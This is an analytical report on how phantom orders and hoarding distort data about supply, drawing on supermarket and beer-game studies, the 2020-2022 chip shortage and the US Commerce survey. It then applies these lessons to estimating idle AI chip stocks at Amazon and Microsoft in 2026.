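When warehouse stock was in the lowest tenth of its range, the warehouse filled 36% of orders, compared with 95% at other times. Stores responded by ordering more often, with the chance that a store would order a given item on a given day rising from 9.6% to 12.8%, which Bray and colleagues report as a 31% increase. The pattern appeared in 60 of the 61 stores with enough data.

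A surge in sales could have produced the same result by emptying the warehouse and the shops together. Bray and colleagues tested this by controlling for combinations of sales, prices and discounts, including the following week's, and for lasting differences between stores and items. The effect remained in all 16 versions of the analysis, and it was stronger for items that the warehouse rationed more. For the most-rationed quarter of items, the chance of an order was 5.7 percentage points higher when warehouse stock was in the lowest tenth than when it was in the next tenth. For the least-rationed quarter, the difference was 1.3 points. Two store managers confirmed in interviews that their staff monitored the warehouse's stock and ordered extra when it ran low, and said they thought it would be negligent not to.

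Bray and colleagues call this an inventory run, by analogy with a bank run, because buyers rush to empty a supplier's stock when each expects the others to do so. In their model, every store sells a product that will eventually become obsolete, and the warehouse receives no new supply. Each store keeps one unit while the warehouse is well stocked, because it can get another immediately. Suppose a store expects to sell ten units before the product becomes obsolete, and a leftover unit costs as much as a missed sale. Their formula then gives a target of seven units for a store that has to rely on its own stock. With 100 stores, the run starts when the warehouse is down to 600 units. Every store takes six more at once, which empties the warehouse even though customers are buying no more than before.

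The real stores behaved less dramatically, but the same figures change in both cases. Shipments and buyers' stocks jump, while use and the total number of units in existence stay the same. If AI chips moved this way from a supplier's warehouse to its customers' warehouses, a count of all the chips ever made would still be right, but the jump in shipments would not mean a jump in computing.

Bray and colleagues estimated how much the runs contributed to the bullwhip effect by simulating stores that could not see the warehouse's stock. Compared with that simulation, the runs increased the bullwhip measures (ratios of standard deviations, not variances) by 6% to 19%. The smallest increase was in shipments of an item to a single store, and the largest was in total orders for an item across stores, because a run makes many stores order at once. Most of the bullwhip effect in this chain came from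 ordering in batches. The standard deviation of shipments was typically 4.6 times that of sales, and the runs accounted for about a tenth of the effect.

Their remedy is to hide the warehouse's stock from the stores. Lee and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, that suppliers share information about production and stock so that buyers don't guard against imaginary shortages. Which advice fits depends on whether the shortage is real. Buyers can relax if they learn that supply is plentiful, but news of a real shortage gives them a reason to rush to buy. Lee and colleagues concede that information alone won't end the competition among buyers when the shortage is real.

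### Panic with no rivals

The supermarket staff had good reasons for stocking up. In *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, Sterman and Dogan (2015) asked whether people would hoard without such reasons. They used a version of the beer game in which customers bought the same amount every week and all the players knew it. Each supplier had one customer, so no rival could take a player's goods, and the factory had no capacity limit. The best strategy was to order exactly what customers bought each week.

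Even so, *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* (Sterman, 2020) reports that 22% of the players placed orders more than 25 times as large as customer demand. Sterman and Dogan modelled each player's decisions statistically and classed 20% of players as showing significant hoarding and phantom ordering. When deliveries faltered, these players raised both their orders and their target stock.

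In an earlier analysis, *When Less Leads to More*, Dogan and Sterman examined 240 players of a game in which customers always bought four cases a week. Only nine players ordered four cases every week for all 48 weeks, and the largest single order was for 40,000 cases. A simple rule that gives too little weight to goods on order explained most players' decisions fairly well, but it failed badly for 16 of them. Eleven of those 16 had a supplier that could run out of stock. When Dogan and Sterman assumed that these 11 ordered more as deliveries slowed, the typical share of variation that their model explained rose from 28% to 59%. The larger orders slowed deliveries further, and the players then ordered still more.

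Some of the extra ordering may have been a sensible response to other people's mistakes. Croson, Donohue and colleagues ran the experiment that Sterman and Dogan built on, and they point out in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* that a player can know the demand perfectly and still not trust teammates to order sensibly. In further versions of the experiment, they announced the best strategy to everyone or replaced the teammates with computers that followed it. The swings in orders became significantly smaller, so distrust explains part of the behaviour. The swings didn't disappear, though, because most players still neglected the goods they had ordered but not yet received.

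Which remedy will work depends on why buyers hoard. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, describes petrol queues after Superstorm Sandy in 2012, where one driver waited in a half-mile line with his tank three-quarters full. A limit on purchases should shorten the queue if such drivers are calculating, but if they are panicking, it may convince more people that there is a real shortage and make the queue longer. A government that limits purchases of AI chips could run the same risk.

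### Four hard cases

The line between phantom orders and hoarding is clear in theory, but some common reasons for holding stock are difficult to classify.

A safety stock is a reserve against unexpected demand or late deliveries. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, 1% of them fail each month, and replacements take three months to arrive. The operator needs about 3,000 spares to keep everything running. If a shortage lengthens the wait to nine months, it needs about 9,000. The larger reserve isn't hoarding, because present use requires it. A reserve of 30,000 would be much harder to explain this way. Croson and colleagues also describe "coordination stock", a reserve against the unpredictable behaviour of other firms in the supply chain. In their supply-chain game, players who started with extra stock placed steadier orders and had lower costs, so a moderate reserve can make order data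 more reliable.

If chips are idle only because their building is behind schedule, the buyer isn't hoarding, but it is if it accepted delivery a year early for fear of losing its place in the queue. The chips in the warehouse look the same in both cases, so the useful evidence is when the buyer expected the building to open at the time it placed the order, and whether it later asked the supplier to postpone delivery.

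Buying ahead of a ban counts as hoarding under the definition used here, even if it is sensible and involves no panic. *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* examines how US households stocked up on rice in 2008, after India banned rice exports. Shops were slow to raise their prices, so households had the same incentive to stock up as during a sale. The researchers compared purchases with later price changes across products and stores, and found more support for anticipation of higher prices than for panic. A similar test for chips would be whether buyers stocked up mainly on the models that a rule later restricted, or on everything they could get.

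A buyer may also hold stock to keep it from rivals. This is neither a phantom order, because the buyer wants delivery, nor hoarding in the strict sense, because the buyer isn't acting out of fear. Liu's example shows how it could be profitable. If the supplier has 620 units and shares them in proportion to orders, the stronger buyer can order 600 and leave its rival no way to make a profit. Liu's main model assumes that buyers sell everything they receive, so a buyer can drive a rival out of the market without leaving any units idle. If buyers could withhold stock, one with 600 units and the market to itself would sell 500 and keep 100.

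An inspector could count stored chips whatever the reason for storing them, but the reason matters a lot for predicting how much computing will take place next year. Chips waiting for a building will start running when the building is ready, while spares will mostly stay on the shelf. A company that hoards may install its stock gradually over several years or sell it once the fear passes.

### Evidence that would separate bluffing from hoarding

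Because the order forms are identical, the best evidence comes from how buyers react when conditions change. The models suggest these differences:

| What happens | A bluffing buyer | A hoarding buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Supply suddenly improves | Cancels or postpones the excess | Accepts deliveries until it has the stock it wants |
| The supplier starts filling orders in sequence | Cuts its order to what it needs | Keeps its order large, and may order sooner |
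| The supplier demands a non-refundable deposit | Cuts its order | Mostly keeps its order, unless the deposit is very costly |
| An inspector compares deliveries with installations | Has installed nearly everything it received | Has a growing stock of idle chips |

No single test is conclusive. A buyer may cancel because its business has collapsed, or because it was hoarding and no longer fears a shortage. Orders with several suppliers for the same project would be strong evidence of bluffing, but each supplier sees only its own order book. An investigator would need to combine the suppliers' order books or see the buyer's internal plans.

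A phantom order can also turn into real stock. If each of the four buyers has ordered 200 chips, supply recovers to 800 and nobody can cancel, each buyer receives 100 more chips than it wanted. The error in the order data then becomes a gap between the number of chips held and the number running. The order book may look most accurate at this point, because the supplier has delivered everything on it.

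### From supermarkets and classrooms to a few giant buyers

The supermarket study shows that inventory runs occur, but its 6–19% figure shouldn't be applied to AI chips. The stores belonged to one company, ordered cheap goods for the next day and had no reason to fear a shortage lasting years. The classroom results are even harder to apply, because a student can order 40,000 imaginary cases on impulse, while a finance department presumably has to approve an order for billions of dollars' worth of chips.

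Having few buyers may weaken both mechanisms. A buyer that places a large share of all orders gains less from each extra unit it requests, because its inflated order also raises the total that the supplier uses to divide the goods. In the formula above, if supply in a shortage is 75 chips per buyer and a missing chip costs four times as much as a surplus one, each buyer would order 297 chips when there are 100 buyers, 225 when there are four and 150 when there are two. Inventory runs may also be less likely, because with few stores, one that holds back may still find something left in the warehouse. Bray and colleagues prove that a run can occur if the number of stores is large enough, but their proof doesn't show what happens with only a handful.

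Rivalry works against these restraints, because each big buyer has a reason to take chips that the others would use. Evidence from supermarkets and beer games can't show whether this pressure outweighs them.

For phantom orders, the contract terms probably matter more than the number of buyers. If the four buyers can't cancel, and lose as much on a surplus chip as on a missing one, they have no reason to exaggerate in the rationing game, and each orders the 100 it needs. The same terms would deter a hoarder much less, because a hoarder wants the chips.

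## The 2020-2022 chip shortage as a test of what governments could see

When the last general chip shortage began in 2020, most buyers could cancel an order without penalty, so they risked little by placing phantom orders. The shortage hit cars, phones and medical devices rather than AI, but it led to probably the closest thing yet to a trial of compute monitoring. During the shortage, the US government asked firms throughout the supply chain how many chips they had ordered, how many they needed and how many they were storing. Nearly every major chipmaker replied, but the published results still didn't show how much of the demand was real.

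### From cancelled orders to a glut

In early 2020 carmakers closed their plants and cut their chip orders. Electronics makers increased theirs because people needed equipment to work and study at home. Chipmakers gave the electronics makers the capacity that carmakers had released. *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn’t Over (Yet)* (2022), a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes this common account as accurate but incomplete.

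Anyone who read TSMC's order book in August 2020 would have got even the direction of car-chip demand wrong. US production of cars and light trucks collapsed from March to June 2020 but was back at 2019 levels by July. Yet C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in the *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) that the company's car-chip customers had continued to cut their demand in the third quarter, and that a "sudden recovery" came only in the fourth. For about three months, American car factories were running normally while the demand that reached the world's largest foundry was still falling. In the *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), Wei said that chips take six months or more to reach a car and pass through several tiers of suppliers, who were presumably drawing on their stocks.

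When the carmakers resumed ordering chips, little production capacity was left for them. Other customers had kept many of TSMC's production lines busy all year, and car chips brought in only about 3% of its revenue, compared with 48% for smartphones. Some firms saw the shortage coming. ITIF (2021), a US technology think tank, reports that the chipmaker On Semiconductor began warning customers about low stocks in late summer 2020, and that Toyota was among the carmakers that took precautions. US vehicle output fell below 2019 levels again in November 2020 and mostly stayed there until August 2022.

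Estimates of lost car production vary, largely because they use different baselines. For 2021, TIME reported 3.9 million fewer cars than the year before, while the U.S. Department of Commerce put output nearly 8 million below expectations. The Chicago Fed gives a worldwide shortfall of over 35 million vehicles for 2020 to 2022 compared with 2019 levels, which includes losses from pandemic closures.

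Susquehanna Financial Group, a US broker, had tracked average chip lead times since 2017. Its figures, as reported by Bloomberg (2021), SemiMedia's *Bloomberg: Chip lead times reached 26.2 weeks* (2022) and fDi Intelligence (which misprints the weeks as days), doubled in two years:

| Month | Average lead time |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | 13.6 weeks |
| March 2021 | 16 weeks |
| April 2021 | 17 weeks |
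| February 2022 | 26.2 weeks |
| May 2022 | 27.1 weeks |
| October 2022 | 25.5 weeks |

Longer lead times inflate orders even if every buyer is honest. A firm that uses 100 chips a week needs 1,360 on order when delivery takes 13.6 weeks, and 2,710 when it takes 27.1. Between May 2020 and May 2022, such a firm would have used about 10,400 chips and ordered about 11,750, 13% more than it used. If lead times then fell back to where they started, the firm could skip more than three months of orders without using fewer chips, and its supplier would see a boom in orders followed by a slump.

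Phantom orders also lengthen quoted lead times. A factory that makes 100 chips a week and has orders for 2,700 will quote a wait of 27 weeks. If buyers are going to cancel a third of those orders, the real wait is 18 weeks, but nobody can tell until the buyers cancel. Estimates of quoted waits also differ. Bain's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner* uses LevaData figures that imply a peak of 36 weeks in January 2022, when Susquehanna's average was about 26.

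The market turned in mid-2022. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* cites a Reuters headline from that July about chips facing a "toilet paper hoarding moment" as the shortage turned to glut. By late 2022, fDi Intelligence reported, chip companies were announcing cost savings and reconsidering investments. Christopher Rolland, the analyst behind Susquehanna's figures, attributed the shorter lead times mostly to lower demand and only partly to greater supply.

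Carmakers, however, were still short of chips. In October 2022 the Chicago Fed reported that most forecasters expected "more normal" supply only in late 2024. Bain found that waits for microcontrollers, the small processors that run individual functions in cars and other machines, remained long even as waits for most other chips shortened. Surplus phone chips can't replace a car's missing brake controller, so a count of all the world's chips would have shown neither the surplus nor the shortage.

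Forecasters closer to the market had also been too optimistic. In July 2021, the best guess of two economists at the Cleveland Fed (2021) was that the shortage's effects on car prices would subside within six to nine months. The same month, Wei expected the shortage to be "greatly reduced" for TSMC's own car-chip customers starting that quarter. US car output did not return to its 2019 level for more than another year.

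### What suppliers knew about stockpiling

TSMC's managers talked openly about stockpiling while the shortage was getting worse. In January 2021, Wei said he expected customers to hold more stock than usual for longer, to protect their supply. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that on 30 March TSMC blamed part of the shortage on "double booking" by clients and warned that the industry risked building too much capacity for less advanced chips. Bloomberg's *U.S.-China Tensions Worsen Chip Crunch, TSMC Chairman Says* (2021) reported that the chairman, Mark Liu, also said tension between the US and China had pushed some firms to double up on orders, while others rushed to fill the market gap left by Huawei after US sanctions. In April, Wei told investors that geopolitical tension was making clients stockpile, according to the South China Morning Post.

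Analysts were worried too. In April 2021 Rolland wrote that the industry "may be over-shipping to true demand". He noted that lead times had already passed their 2018 peak, which came just before a year of falling sales. A month later, in Bloomberg's *Chip Crisis in ‘Danger Zone’ as Wait Times Reach New Record* (2021), he listed inventory accumulation, larger safety stocks and double ordering as the "bad behavior" that long waits encourage.

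These statements mix phantom orders with hoarding, but Liu had evidence of hoarding in particular. He told TIME later in 2021 that more chips were going into factories than coming out in products, so "there are people definitely accumulating chips who-knows-where in the supply chain". He had his staff compare several kinds of data to work out which customers needed chips urgently and which were stockpiling, then delayed orders from some valued clients. TSMC had never needed to do this before.

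Liu's observation is the best evidence of hoarding from the time, but it can also be explained without hoarding. If chips take six months to reach a finished car, the chips in cars finished today entered the supply chain six months ago. When the flow of chips into the chain is growing by 30% a year, it will exceed the flow out by about 14% even if nobody hoards. TSMC's output of microcontrollers grew by about 30% between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2021.

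Missing parts have a similar effect. The average petrol or diesel car contains more than 1,000 chips, and a carmaker that lacks one of them may end up with a pile of the others. TSMC also had a motive to stress stockpiling, because carmakers were blaming it for the shortage. But TSMC delayed orders from valued clients, which was likely to hurt its business more than an excuse would help it, so Liu probably believed what he said.

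### The Commerce Department asks the industry

The US government tried to get a wider view than any one supplier had. On 24 September 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) invited chipmakers, distributors and chip users around the world to answer a long questionnaire within 45 days. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, also enforces US export controls, including those on AI chips. It had led a review of chip supply that President Biden ordered in February. Now it wanted to find gaps in the data, bottlenecks and "potential inconsistent demand signals", a phrase that plausibly covers double ordering.

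Producers and users each got 13 questions. The bureau asked producers for:

- the top three customers for each product with a large backlog, and their shares of its sales
- lead times in 2019 and now, for each stage of production
- days of stock, split into finished, unfinished and incoming goods
- the book-to-bill ratio for the past three years, which is the value of new orders divided by the value of goods billed
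- the method they used to allocate scarce chips

It asked users how much they had bought in 2019 and 2021, how much they ordered in an average month, how many days of stock they held and what share of their orders went through distributors. For the chips hardest to get, it also asked how many they would buy over the next six months if there were no shortage, and how many they expected to get.

The answers to these questions could have exposed phantom orders. Suppose a firm orders 1,000 units of a chip a month, or 6,000 over six months, but would buy only 3,600 in that time if supply were unlimited. Unless its business is shrinking or it is changing how much stock it keeps, many of its orders are probably phantoms. The bureau could also have added up what users said they had ordered from a chipmaker and compared the total with that chipmaker's backlog. This comparison would work only if most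 of the important buyers answered truthfully and in detail.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), whose members account for 98% of the US chip industry by revenue, objected to the exercise. It said that contracts often oblige chipmakers to keep customers' names secret, and that production levels are business secrets. The bureau had promised to keep confidential answers out of the public file, but the association warned that disclosure could be "extremely damaging". It also said it didn't see how the information would help, and it feared that the government would use it to decide who got chips. It argued that "misallocation is not at the heart of the issue", because demand had risen everywhere and the remedy was more factories.

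The association had no figures of its own on book-to-bill ratios or on the stock held by its members or the wider industry. It did know that distributors handled about half of the industry's revenue on average, and that the share ranged from 25% to 85% among companies. So for about half of their sales, many chipmakers knew only that a distributor had bought the chips.

More than 150 companies had replied to the U.S. Department of Commerce's voluntary request for information on the semiconductor supply chain by the time it published its findings on 25 January 2022. The department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* lists nearly every major chipmaker among them, along with companies from several industries that use chips. *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* (Shepardson, 2022) reported Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as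 saying that "in a few instances" the department hadn't got what it needed and would approach those firms individually.

The department's main findings were that the median buyer's demand for the chips it highlighted was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, that wafer production capacity was the main bottleneck, and that respondents expected the shortage to last at least another six months. It also found that the worst shortages were in microcontrollers, analog chips and optoelectronics, many of which were made on old processes. This information helped officials see that subsidies for the most advanced factories would not fix the problem quickly.

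The summary gives no book-to-bill ratios and no estimate of double ordering, although the bureau had asked questions that bear on both.

### The fall from 40 days to five

The most widely quoted result was that buyers' median stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, presents this as the stock held by chip users in general. In the longer summary, the figure covers only responding users' stocks of the products that presented "the greatest challenge to acquire". Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* adds that the figure came from just 25 users and described stocks in September 2021.

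Because the question covered only scarce chips, a firm could hoard on a large scale and still pull the published median down. Suppose a firm uses 100 kinds of chip and has three days' stock of one and 90 days' stock of each of the others. Its average is 89 days, but if asked about the chip that is hardest to get, it would correctly answer three.

The comparison with 2019 also exaggerates the change. Stocks of any chip go up and down for ordinary reasons. If officials pick the chips that were scarcest in 2021 and check stocks of the same chips in 2019, they will usually find that firms held more, even if typical stocks haven't changed. Part of the fall from 40 days to five must come from this selection. The published figures can't show how much, because they don't include stocks of the chips that were easy to get.

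The figure is still useful for judging the risk of factory shutdowns. One missing chip can stop a production line, so the stock of the scarcest chip determines whether a factory runs. The department pointed out that a disruption that closed a chip plant abroad for two or three weeks could shut an American factory with only three to five days of chips in reserve. But the figure doesn't show that chip buyers as a group had used up their stocks.

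The survey also missed a great deal of stock, because its headline number left out chips held by distributors and by firms that didn't answer. A firm with a full warehouse had good reason not to tell a government that was looking for hoarders. TIME reported that many Chinese firms were stockpiling for fear of US sanctions, and those firms had even less reason to answer an American questionnaire. Nonresponse therefore wasn't random, and it probably made stocks look lower than they were.

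Even the firms that answered may have had a reason to misreport. If the association's members feared that the government would allocate chips, their customers could have expected the same and reported high needs and low stocks to get a larger share. This would be the rationing game again, with firms exaggerating their needs to a ministry instead of a supplier. It is unknown whether any respondent did this, but analysts can't rule it out in a survey taken during a shortage.

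Politics may also have encouraged a simple message. The press release tied the results to a bill that included $52 billion for American chip production, which the industry association also wanted. Its headline claimed that the data confirmed an urgent need to pass the bill. Leopold (2022) objected in *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data* that the data mostly confirmed that supply chains were still disrupted.

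### Real demand, lost capacity or hoarding

Three explanations of the shortage competed at the time. The industry association emphasised real demand, and had strong evidence for it. The industry sold almost 100 billion chips in June 2021, a record for one month. The Chicago Fed also cites an estimate that the average number of chips per vehicle doubled between 2017 and 2021, which is growth of roughly 19% a year. About 95% of the chips in a petrol or diesel car are mature chips (those made on older processes), and analysts estimated that capacity for these grew by only 2% a year. That gap would eventually cause a shortage even without a pandemic or hoarding, unless other users of mature chips gave up their share.

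The rising number of chips per car also weakens one of the stronger signs of stockpiling. From September 2020 to August 2021, monthly sales of chips designed for cars ran above their previous record, set in 2018, although carmakers spent most of those months building fewer cars than before the pandemic. But if the number of chips per car grew steadily, it rose by about two-thirds between 2018 and 2021. A carmaker that built 20% fewer cars would still have needed about a third more chips.

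Lost capacity explains some specific shortages well, but not the whole shortage, because the industry was selling more chips than ever during the months when production was disrupted. Cold weather cut the power to chip plants in Texas in February 2021. In March a fire at a Japanese factory owned by Renesas, which has nearly 20% of the market for microcontrollers in cars and other machines, stopped some production lines for three months. Covid outbreaks later closed factories in Malaysia, which handles an estimated 7% of the world's chip supply.

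The case for hoarding rests on TSMC's statements, Rolland's suspicions and the glut that followed. The low stocks in the Commerce survey count against the simplest version of that case, in which all buyers were stockpiling chips and could have ended the shortage by stopping. At least some important users had almost none of the chips they needed most. The Cleveland Fed found that transport equipment makers were using 68.5% of their capacity in spring 2021, 6.7 percentage points below the 2019 average, which is hard to explain if they had plenty of chips.

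This evidence is still consistent with some firms hoarding while others ran out, as happens in an inventory run. Hoarding one kind of chip could also have caused shortages of another, because a phone maker that orders too many power-management chips takes up factory time that could have gone to car chips made on the same process. A shortage first empties the stocks of the buyers it hits, who then learn to hold more. The Chicago Fed describes carmakers and their suppliers "scrambling to rebuild buffer stocks" afterwards. Low stocks in September 2021 are therefore compatible with a glut in July 2022.

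Most likely, real demand grew while the supply of mature chips could hardly expand, accidents made the shortage worse, and double ordering and stockpiling then lengthened the queue and hid its true size. None of these sources quantifies how much hoarding contributed. Worldwide chip sales were on course to be 28% higher in 2021 than in 2019, while users told the Commerce Department that their demand for the scarcest chips had risen by up to 17%. Stockpiling might explain part of the gap, but the two figures cover different chips and the first is in dollars, so the comparison can't establish whether it does.

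### What carries over to AI chips

AI chips differ from the chips in this shortage in ways that mostly help an observer.

| | Chips in the 2020-2022 shortage | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Typical price | Under a dollar on average | Often tens of thousands of dollars |
| Number sold a year | Over a trillion | Millions |
| Manufacture | For cars, mostly older processes at many firms | Advanced processes, nearly all at TSMC |
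| Route to the user | About half of revenue through distributors | Mostly through server makers to large cloud companies |

Nobody could have tracked a trillion chips one by one. In 2020 TSMC alone made 11,617 different products for 510 customers (TSMC, 2021). A few million AI chips of a few dozen designs are much easier to track, and one foundry's production records cover nearly all of them. No company's records covered car chips as completely in 2021.

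Price also changes buyers' incentives. A carmaker missing one cheap microcontroller may lose the sale of a whole car, while a spare costs perhaps a dollar or two, so it has a strong reason to exaggerate its orders when chips are rationed. A cloud company missing an AI chip loses only the income from that chip, while a surplus chip ties up tens of thousands of dollars and loses value as newer models come out. Buyers of AI chips will therefore probably inflate their orders and stockpile less for each chip they need, unless suppliers let them cancel for free.

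When a survey covers only a few large buyers, one refusal leaves a bigger gap than it would among thousands of firms, but the gap is easier to estimate. If five companies held equal shares of the world's AI chips and one didn't answer, a fifth of the stock would be unknown. Officials would still know whose chips were missing and could estimate the number from suppliers' records. In 2021, by contrast, they couldn't list all the firms that might be holding stock.

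AI chips are harder to monitor than car chips in one respect. The car chip shortage idled assembly lines and left fewer cars for sale, so economists could check what firms told them. There is no public count of what AI chips produce, so if a cloud company said it was short of chips while keeping thousands in storage, outsiders would have no similar evidence to check its claim against.

The weaknesses of the Commerce survey would also affect a similar survey of AI chips. Firms with large stocks would still have reasons not to disclose them, a median for the scarcest products would be a poor guide to the total, and lead times would reflect phantom orders. More recent experience with ordinary chips isn't encouraging either. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed American industry on its use of mature chips, and its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*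 concluded that end users had limited visibility into their own supply.

The supply chain for AI chips isn't necessarily shorter than the one for car chips. When carmakers blamed TSMC for the shortage, Liu replied, "You are my customer's customer's customer". A cloud company that buys its Nvidia servers from Foxconn is just as far removed from TSMC. TSMC can count the AI chips it makes, but to find out who is storing them, it would have to piece together other firms' data, as Liu's staff did in 2021.

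## AI chips held in stock: waiting for power, and bought ahead of rules

In October 2026 Business Insider published details of internal emails from Amazon, which had begun taking delivery of AI chips before it could switch them on, a process it calls Early Rack Receipt. According to Sunil (2026), in *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August and another $3 billion each month "for the foreseeable future". Some AWS sites had space for more racks but not enough power, so the racks went to intermediate warehouses. At least one AWS team lacked "a clear forecasted path" for getting the racks into data centres.

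Amazon did not deny storing the racks. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* quotes a spokesperson who called it "best business practice". According to SecurityDog's *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (2026), the spokesperson also denied that the company as a whole lacked a workable plan for installing the racks. The claim and the denial could both be true, since one team may lack a forecast that another team has.

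### How many chips Amazon was storing

The emails give dollar values, so any estimate of the number of chips depends on the price of a rack. HSBC analysts estimated in 2024 that a 72-GPU rack of the previous version, the GB200, would sell for about $3 million. A GB300 rack presumably costs more.

| Assumed price of a rack | Chips expected in August | Chips expected each month after that |
|---|---|---|
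| $3 million | 120,000 | 72,000 |
| $4 million | 90,000 | 54,000 |
| $5 million | 72,000 | 43,200 |

At $4 million a rack and roughly 2.5 H100s per chip, based on Nvidia's published speeds, the August deliveries come to about 225,000 H100-equivalents. JPMorgan estimated in June that the industry would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, or about 1.4 million a month, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the rental market (Parekh, 2026). Amazon's later deliveries under this process would be about 4% of the world total.

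The number of chips in the warehouses depends on both these deliveries and how long each chip stays there. If 54,000 chips arrive every month, Amazon has 54,000 idle chips at any time if each waits one month, and 324,000 if each waits six. None of the accounts of the emails gives the waiting time, so nobody outside Amazon can work out the size of the stock from them.

Part of the stock may also be racks that would previously have sat idle in suppliers' warehouses. Before this process, AWS took ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre, and suppliers bore the cost of financing them until then. If Amazon now owns those racks while they wait, its chip holdings rise, but the number of chips running and the number in existence stay the same. Anyone who compared Amazon's holdings before and after the change could therefore think it was stockpiling when it had only started paying for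 racks earlier.

But fear of scarcity clearly played a part. SecurityDog explains that Amazon pays earlier because a supplier might otherwise give the scarce hardware to someone else. The racks are idle because they lack power, but if racks had been plentiful, Amazon could have asked for delivery once the power was ready. Early Rack Receipt is therefore hoarding in the sense used here, even if it is also good business.

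### Why it can pay to own chips that aren't running

A rough calculation supports Amazon's claim that the practice makes sense. If it stores $5 billion worth of racks for a month, borrows at 8% a year and writes the racks off evenly over five years, the interest is about $33 million and the loss of value about $83 million. The total is about $117 million, with the difference due to rounding.

Amazon would lose rental income if the power arrived before the racks. In October, an index of on-demand rents for the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, stood at $6.01 per GPU per hour, according to 龙 in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. At that rate, 90,000 chips would earn about $395 million in a month. Storing the racks is worthwhile if there is at least a 30% chance that the building would otherwise stand empty for that month. Amazon's large customers probably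 pay much less than the on-demand rate. If they pay half as much, the chance has to be at least about 59%.

A missing chip therefore costs about 3.4 times as much as a surplus one, or 1.7 times as much at the lower rent. This ratio is high enough to make some hoarding rational, but far lower than the ratio for a carmaker missing a one-dollar part.

Power is also hard to schedule. The research firm Bernstein notes that power permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and computer hardware all progress at different speeds. In West Texas, Amazon has had to pay for construction workers' housing because plumbers and electricians are scarce. It also has an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", which tracks, among other things, grid agreements that Amazon could lose if a project misses its milestones. A company in that position has another reason to keep racks nearby, since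 it might lose its power, as well as waste rent, if a building sits empty.

In 2023, Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AWS's infrastructure, promised the chief executive that AWS's capacity shortage would end before 2027. Amazon now expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 too.

The financing of these chips may make them harder to trace. The Financial Times reported in October that Amazon wanted to sell about $8 billion worth of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to a separate company, in which it would own no shares, and rent them back. Amazon would own fewer chips but use as many as before. An observer who counts chips by legal owner would record a large transfer even if the chips stayed in place.

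### Are most AI chips idle?

Microsoft, like Amazon, has admitted the problem. In late 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in, but he didn't say how many. The writer Ed Zitron (2026) has since made a much stronger claim in *Where're All The AI Chips?* He believes that most of the GPUs in the current buildout are in storage, and that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by cloud companies that take years to install what they buy.

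Zitron's best evidence concerns Microsoft. In August 2026, he and The Guardian reported that Microsoft had about 2.2 million chips, citing a source familiar with the company's GPU capacity. Zitron later added that these amounted to 1.993 gigawatts of capacity and about $50 billion worth of GPUs, mostly H100s and H200s. In September, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had about 12 gigawatts of total data-centre capacity, of which only about 2 gigawatts centred on AI chips.

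The two reports roughly agree on how much AI compute Microsoft runs. The H100s in the Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe each need 1.25 kilowatts, excluding cooling. At that rate, 2.2 million chips would draw 2.75 gigawatts. Zitron's figure works out to only 0.9 kilowatts per chip, perhaps because it leaves out part of each server or because Microsoft has many older chips that draw less.

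Neither report shows how many chips Microsoft has bought, and Zitron's argument depends on that figure. The other 10 gigawatts run ordinary servers and other equipment, so they aren't evidence of idle GPUs, but they show that a company can announce gigawatts of new capacity without adding the same amount of AI compute.

Nvidia's sales give Zitron some support. The largest cloud companies bought $49 billion of products from Nvidia in a single quarter, roughly the value of all the GPUs in Zitron's Microsoft data. If Microsoft made a quarter of those purchases, it would now be spending about $49 billion a year, and it has been buying for several years. It could therefore have a large stock of idle chips. However, Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment as well as chips, and Zitron says he couldn't verify whether the data covered all of Microsoft's GPUs or left out a separate allocation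 for OpenAI.

Zitron's claim about the whole industry can be tested by asking how long chips would have to wait for it to be true. JPMorgan's estimates imply that annual shipments grew from 10.1 million chips in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, or by a factor of 1.61. If shipments had always grown at that rate, no chips had been retired and every chip waited L years before installation, then

idle share of all chips shipped = 1 − 1.61^(−L)

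| Average wait | Idle share |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 38% |
| 17 months | 50% |

For most AI chips to be idle, the average chip would have to wait about a year and a half before being used. Some projects have probably had delays that long, but such a long average is hard to believe, because cloud companies would have had to keep ordering chips while the typical rack from early 2025 was still unused. An average wait of three to ten months, which would leave between a tenth and a third of chips idle, fits better with the statements from Amazon and Microsoft. Even a tenth is a large number of chips. Because shipments are growing fast, the same delays leave a larger share of chips idle than they would in a stable industry.

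Chips can sit idle even when rents are high. In October, the on-demand rent for a B200 was close to its March record of $6.11 an hour and about 40% above its January low, while Amazon was filling warehouses with chips. Renters want chips that have power, so chips in storage don't lower the rent. The high rents are still evidence against the idea that buyers were speculating on demand that didn't exist, because customers were renting the chips that were running.

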